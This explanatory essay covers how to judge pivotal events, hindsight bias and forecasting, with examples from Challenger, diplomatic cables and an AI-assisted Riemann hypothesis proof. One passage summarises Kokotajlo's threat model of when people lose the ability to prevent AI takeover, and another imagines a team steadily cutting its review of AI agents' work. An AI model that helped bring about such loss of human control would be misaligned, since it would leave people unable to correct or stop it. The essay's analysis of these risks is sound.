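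The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing seven astronauts. Hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets on several earlier flights. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people get used to departures from a standard because nothing terrible has happened yet.

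Challenger also shows that a disaster can have both a gradual build-up and a pivotal decision. The evening before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying in such cold weather, but their managers overruled them. A delay was a real option, so the decision to launch was pivotal for the loss of Challenger that day. But a delay would not have repaired the seals. The years people spent getting used to seal damage better explain why NASA was at risk of losing a shuttle at all.

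Comparing each period only with the one before it can hide a gradual decline. Suppose a software team starts by reviewing every change its AI agents make, then each quarter cuts the share it reviews by a tenth. No single cut looks serious, but after two years the team reviews only 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of the changes. The analyst should compare current practice with the original standard, and check how often the team granted exceptions or postponed repairs.

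Laugé, Sarriegi and Torres, who write about emergency management, conclude from the work of Turner and Vaughan that crises often develop over a long time while people ignore or miss the warnings. However, organisations that never suffer a disaster ignore warnings too. Evidence of neglect is therefore more convincing if the analyst can show that the neglect was worse than at similar organisations that had no disaster.

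### The point of no return

An outcome can become unavoidable long before it happens. Suppose the power company needs 12 months to set up a training programme that would raise repair to 5 points a month. It has to decide on the programme by the end of month 17, when resilience is still 66 and customers have noticed nothing. This *point of no return* comes 13 months before the failure. After it, only a faster remedy could keep the power on.

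In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that the date to watch for AI is the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day could come years before anyone deploys an AI system with superhuman general abilities.

Kokotajlo describes several ways this could happen. A dangerous superhuman system might be almost ready for use when nobody knows how to make it safe and other developers are about to build their own. Businesses might come to depend on less capable AI systems faster than safety research advances, until economic and political pressure makes it impossible to change course. AI persuasion tools might divide people into hostile camps that can no longer discuss the danger seriously. In each case, an analyst who searched for the pivotal event in the weeks before a visible takeover would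 be looking in the wrong period.

The point of no return is very hard to date because it depends on both how fast things are getting worse and how long a remedy would take. If the power company knows only that it is losing between 1.5 and 3 points a month overall, the failure could come anywhere from month 20 to month 40. If the training programme could also take anywhere from 6 to 24 months to set up, the last chance to decide on it could fall anywhere from four months before the decline began to month 34.

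There may be no single date for the point of no return, since people can lose influence gradually. Suppose the best available action has an 80% chance of preventing the outcome, and this chance shrinks by a tenth of its current value every month. If "no return" means a chance below 20%, the date falls in month 14. With a limit of 10% it falls in month 20, and with a limit of 5% in month 27. An analyst who names a date should therefore also state the limit. For someone deciding whether to act, knowing how much the chance would fall in another month of waiting is more useful than knowing the date. In this example, the chance falls by 8 percentage points in the first month but only about 1 point in month 20, when it drops below 10%.

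## Judge events as they happen, and correct for hindsight

The power company passed its point of no return 13 months before its customers noticed anything. Preventing such an outcome requires judging events as they happen, before all the evidence exists. Waiting brings more evidence, but people who know how events turned out tend to forget how uncertain the outcome once was.

### The ideal chronicler

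In 1965 the philosopher Arthur Danto imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything that has happened up to the present and can analyse all of it. He argued that even this chronicler could not tell how significant a current event was, because its significance depends on later events. For example, nobody in 1618 could have known that the Thirty Years' War had begun, because nobody could have known how long it would last.

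The transformer's advantage over older designs grew with compute, so its importance depended partly on how many chips companies would buy after 2017.

Danto's argument rules out certainty but still allows forecasting. An observer in 2017 could have given odds that transformers would dominate language modelling by 2023. The argument is strongest against open-ended labels such as "historic", which depend on what future historians will care about, and weaker against questions with a named outcome and a date, such as whether DeepSeek's R1 would lead Baidu to release a model's weights by the end of 2025.

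### Two million diplomatic cables

*Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) tested Danto's argument on 1,952,029 US State Department cables from 1973 to 1979. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of them, or 0.09%, for the official record of American foreign policy. Most of the others dealt with routine matters such as travel schedules. The researchers treated each cable as a stand-in for an event, and the historians' choice as the later judgment of its importance.

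The officials who wrote the cables had marked how secret each one was, how staff should handle it and whether it needed high-level attention, but they had not rated its historical importance directly. The researchers gave weights to 22 such details and added them up to measure how important each cable had seemed at the time.

They judged this measure by its *precision*, the share of flagged cables that historians later chose, and its *recall*, the share of chosen cables that it flagged. The F1 score combines the two:

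F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score is 1 for a perfect predictor and close to zero if either precision or recall is close to zero. The officials' markings scored well when half of the cables in the sample were ones historians had chosen, but the score fell sharply as the researchers added more cables that historians had not chosen.

| Other cables for each chosen one | Best F1 score from the officials' markings |
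|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.24 |
| 1,132 (the full collection) | 0.05 |

Rarity has this effect even if the predictor's skill stays the same. Suppose a reader flags 80% of important cables and wrongly flags 5% of unimportant ones. With 1,000 of each, the reader flags 800 important cables and 50 unimportant ones, so precision is 94% and F1 is 0.86. If there are instead 1,132,000 unimportant cables, the reader wrongly flags 56,600 of them, and precision falls to 1.4% and F1 to 0.03. If one AI announcement in a thousand is pivotal for some outcome, about 98% of the announcements flagged by an equally skilled analyst would not be pivotal.

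To approximate the ideal chronicler, Risi and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on the text of the cables and the officials' markings. They taught it with the historians' choices for 1973 to 1978, then tested it on 1979.

| Cables from 1979 | Officials' markings | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 770 | 200 |
| Flagged and chosen by historians | 17 | 27 |
| Chosen by historians but missed | 151 | 141 |
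| Precision | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Recall | 10% | 16% |
| F1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The model scored about four times as high as the officials' markings, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. The markings favoured secret and urgent messages, while the model gave more weight to a cable's subject. Matthew Connelly, a historian on the team, speaks of "a kind of narcissism of the present" in Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019).

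But the model missed 84% of the chosen cables. It gave an especially low rank to one from a review of a State Department policy against hiring gay people. That cable was an unclassified administrative message, unlike any other chosen cable. Scholars now see it as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights. A model trained on what mattered in the past can easily miss an event that matters for a new reason.

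The study may make prediction look somewhat harder than it is. Historians didn't need to include every cable about the same negotiation, and 83 of the model's 173 false alarms were about the same subjects as cables it had correctly flagged. The officials also recognised some of the biggest events, since eight of their ten highest-scoring cables were about events as important as the Iranian Revolution.

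The model is more useful for drawing up a long list than for identifying the few most important cables. With a lower cut-off, it could discard 96% of the cables and keep 80% of those the historians chose. For 1979, that would leave about 13,000 cables, including about 134 of the 168 chosen. An analyst of AI can similarly keep a long list of events to check later, instead of announcing a few turning points at the time.

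### Knowing how it ended

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the opposite error, thinking afterwards that an outcome was easier to predict than it was. He gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked how likely each of four endings had been. He didn't tell one group how the war ended, and he told each of four other groups that a different ending had occurred.

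| Ending | Average estimate without knowing the ending | Average estimate from people who thought it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

People rated each ending 15 to 23 percentage points more likely if they thought it had happened. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending, but the bias remained.

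People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their estimates. After two weeks, 67% of the students remembered giving higher chances than they really had to events they believed had happened. After three to six months, 84% did.

Hindsight can make a pivotal event look expected. Suppose an AI failure had a 30% chance of happening, so its contingency was 70% on García-Montoya and Mahoney's scale. If hindsight raises the estimated chance to 50%, its contingency also appears to be only 50%.

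Beliefs about how the world works also affect which alternatives seem possible. Philip Tetlock asked specialists whether Soviet communism would have become milder if the party had removed Stalin in the late 1920s. Conservatives were more likely to reject the idea, because they thought the system itself produced the terror. Tetlock also found that experts judged hypothetical archive evidence more harshly when it contradicted their views. Someone who thinks computing power drives AI progress may too readily assume that a rival would soon have made any given discovery.

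Thinking about alternatives can help correct for hindsight, but it can also go too far. When Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow had experts consider many specific ways the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 could have ended more violently, the experts gave such endings a higher total probability. An analyst who imagines enough detailed alternatives can make almost any event look contingent.

Studying only famous events creates a further bias. Suppose that over ten years, 200 AI results shock experts and 3,800 do not, and that 10 results in each group prove pivotal. A historian who studies only the 20 pivotal results will find that half of them shocked experts, and may conclude that shock is a reliable sign. But the other 190 shocking results were not pivotal, so anyone who called every shocking result pivotal would be wrong 95% of the time. Shock is still informative, because a result that shocks experts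 is 19 times as likely to be pivotal as one that does not. The historian can calculate these figures only by also counting the results that did not prove pivotal.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose *zeros* (the inputs for which it equals zero) govern how prime numbers are distributed. It states that, apart from one well-understood group, all the zeros have a real part of 1/2. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times reported that two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

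Some people had called this proof a warning sign in advance. In October 2024 the number theorist Andrew Sutherland said he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the hypothesis, according to Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*. Two months later, Eliezer Yudkowsky told readers to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved it, and to start feeling that way immediately. Such statements are better evidence than a label chosen afterwards. But neither gave a probability, date or measurable consequence, so we can't tell from the proof alone whether they were right about what it would mean.

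Forecasters mostly expected a proof much later. According to Mowshowitz, the projected date on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035 shortly before the announcement and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. He adds that many users had not updated their forecasts, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier. In October the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050". The hypothesis was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with unusually accurate track records, had given a 10% chance that another of these problems would be solved by the end of the year.

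A few people predicted the timing correctly, but a correct guess picked out afterwards is weak evidence of foresight. In July 2026, one social media user predicted that the proof would come on November 21, which was only a day late. The user also predicted in the same post that Gödel's theorem would be refuted the following February, so the post was closer to a joke than a forecast. Matt Schwartz has a better claim to foresight, because in December 2024 he bet at even odds that a proof would appear by the end of 2026, and won $200.

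The case for a gradual build-up is also strong, since AI had already produced several major results that year.

| 2026 | Earlier result |
|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI model resolves a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points |
| August | Claude gives up on the Riemann hypothesis and turns to a related question |
| September | OpenAI solves the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium problem |
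| October 6 | OpenAI releases hundreds of results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis |

Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* covers the August attempt, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) covers the September result.

The October proof ruled out zeros with a real part above 7/8, as Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques* explains. Mathematicians could previously exclude only a margin that grew thinner further up the line. Alpöge called the October release the most significant moment in the history of mathematics, six weeks before he published his own proof. Proving the full hypothesis meant lowering the limit from 7/8 to 1/2. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, described the quasi-Riemann result as a "colossal shock" and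 the full proof as far more shocking, so the full proof was a jump even though it followed a major advance.

It is not yet clear whether the November proof depended on the October release. At first glance, Keating thought the November proof used "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof. But Alpöge's timeline starts with OpenAI's October 6 announcement about Stepanov determinants, and he describes his argument as a descendant of Stepanov's. OpenAI's release may therefore have made the November proof come sooner, even if the quasi-Riemann proof did not.

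A rival human draft appeared within hours of Alpöge's announcement. Alessandro Maria Masullo had worked without AI for almost 12 years and had planned to spend another year on his 940-page manuscript, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*. According to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, his former supervisor, Brian Conrad, considered the proof credible and without major gaps. But page 522 contained a reminder to state and prove the main theorems, and within about eight hours readers had reported problems they had found with AI's help. The draft is therefore weak evidence that a human proof was only a year away.

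Other AI teams are better evidence of a short replacement lag. Alpöge's timeline covers less than six weeks, and OpenAI had a model strong enough to prove the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. As with many simultaneous discoveries, somebody else might well have found a proof within a year or two. If so, Alpöge and Claude's work would be pivotal to having a proof by the end of 2026, but probably not by the end of 2028.

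### Whether the skill carries over

Yudkowsky called the proof a canary in a coal mine. The proof could be a very important sign of what AI can do without causing much of what follows, just as a canary's death warns miners of gas but does not produce it. It would become a cause if its methods helped build stronger AI, or if people changed their plans because of it.

Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. He compares the result to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not weapons-grade but might become so if the same process continues. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, likewise argues that AI research demands less intellect than the Riemann hypothesis did. He thinks the remaining obstacles are specialist know-how, practical connections and experiments, according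 to Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'*.

Understanding AI raises the opposite possibility, that the skill does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that AI will make less difference in fields that depend on experiments, and describes mixed results in physics. One of its examples, an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity, is a weak test because no human has produced one either.

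Both views could be right about the fields they emphasise, since a wedding plan, unlike a proof, has no definite test. They conflict over AI research, which falls between the two. A computer can score a new model automatically, but a large training run takes months and costs far more than checking a proof. Wang lists experimentation as a remaining obstacle, and it may be a large one.

The proof does little to settle this dispute. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that the skill carries over widely and that it is confined to mathematics and code. The analyst would have given a proof in 2026 a 12% chance on the first view and a 10% chance on the second. The likelihood ratio is only 1.2, so the proof raises the probability of wide carry-over from 50% to 55%. A major result in experimental biology might have had a 30% chance on the first view and a 5% chance on the second, and would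 raise the probability to 86%.

| Question | Evidence for wide carry-over | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Does training on proofs help elsewhere? | Models that receive extra training only in mathematics also get better at planning experiments | They improve only at mathematics and code |
| Is AI research speeding up? | By the end of 2027, the compute needed for a given score falls much faster than before, with similar staff and chips | It falls at the old rate |
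| How much did the mathematician contribute? | Models produce comparable results from a bare statement of the problem | They need a specialist to choose the approach |

The second row is the closest to Yudkowsky's concern. The third row matters because Alpöge says he guided Claude to the right setting before it overtook him. Mathematicians may also learn how far the proof relied on new concepts, but this could take months or years. The answer would reveal more about Claude's originality than about its ability in other fields.

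### The retracted Erdős claim

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder reported that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing these problems, quickly called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed, and Weil deleted his post.

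The claim failed because nobody had first checked what "open" meant. Alpöge's claim held up because he had published something others could check within a day, and nobody disputed that the problem was unsolved.

The retraction was poor evidence that AI would remain unable to solve such problems. Seven months later, an OpenAI model resolved an open Erdős conjecture. Anyone scoring Weil's claim should still count it as false, despite this later success.

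Finding scattered papers was also a more useful skill than it seemed after the embarrassment. Keating noted that the quasi-Riemann proof combined many ideas that people had already tried. GPT-5's literature searches may have been an early sign of the ability to combine ideas this way, although nobody has shown a connection.

### Thresholds that companies set in advance

AI companies' safety frameworks also classify milestones in advance. They list dangerous capabilities, such as giving novices substantial help in making biological weapons, and the protections the company will add if tests show that a model has them. The company then does not have to decide how to respond in the middle of a launch.

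These thresholds have worked better as triggers for precautions than as records of when a capability arrived. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added the protections for its next risk level because it could not rule out that the model needed them. It said it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July. This policy accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangerous models, which is sensible if a miss would be much worse than a false alarm. But a historian cannot use either release to date when AI became able to help novices make weapons.

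In April 2025 OpenAI also removed persuasion from the categories of capability that its framework tracked, and said it would handle the risk in other ways. A company may have good reasons to revise its list, but unless it keeps the old definitions, nobody can check whether those definitions would have identified the right events.

### Keep a register of judgements

An analyst can guard against both errors by writing down a milestone and its expected consequences before it happens. The example below shows what someone could have written about the Riemann hypothesis in December 2024. The probabilities are invented.

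| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Milestone | Two independent programs accept an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| Chance by the end of 2026 | 10% |
| Expected consequence | Within a year of the proof, AI training efficiency improves at twice its earlier rate |
| Chance of the consequence if the milestone occurs | 40% |
| Chance over the same year if it does not | 20% |
| Review dates | One month, one year and three years after the milestone |
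| Case for gradual change | Efficiency was already improving faster, and the proof came from the same trend |

The gap between 40% and 20% measures how strong a sign the analyst expects the milestone to be. To call the milestone a cause, the analyst would still need to estimate what would happen without it.

The value of a forecast depends on how its question is worded. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes a project that collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The median for 2030 was about 20%, according to *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel.

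The superforecaster in that interview, Dan Mayland, gave only 2% for 2027, because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, accepts the solution. Its rules require at least two years to pass after publication, so a proof published in November 2026 cannot count before November 2028. Mayland's 2% will therefore probably be a good forecast of the official answer, even though AI had solved two of these problems by the end of 2026. Asking about a checked proof instead of a prize would have revealed more about AI's abilities.

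Mayland also uses a *pre-mortem*, in which he imagines that his forecast has turned out wrong and works out why. A second person can test the whole judgement in a similar way by arguing that the outcome built up gradually. For the Riemann proof, they would point to the results from May to October and ask what would have been different if the proof had come a year later. If the two people toss a coin to decide who argues which side, and agree beforehand what evidence would count, this should reduce the double standard Tetlock found.

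At the one-month review, the analyst can check whether the event happened as people described it, which would have caught the Erdős mistake. At the one-year review, the analyst may be able to measure the expected consequence. The three-year review is for slower effects.

At each review, the analyst can score old forecasts with the *Brier score*, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The superforecasters' 10% forecast for another Millennium problem scored 0.81. That is a bad score, but one miss does not prove they were badly calibrated, because events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

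A long run of forecasts is more informative. Suppose an analyst gives ten events an 80% chance of proving pivotal, and only three do. The analyst's average score is (3 × 0.2² + 7 × 0.8²) ÷ 10 = 0.46. Forecasting 30% each time would have scored 0.21, so the analyst should be much slower to call events pivotal.

The register should also include events that seemed unimportant, because otherwise the analyst will never discover what they missed. An analyst who logs 500 events a year and flags 20 could also review a random 48 of the other 480. Finding one pivotal event among the 48 would suggest that the analyst had missed about ten in total, though an estimate based on a single case is very uncertain.
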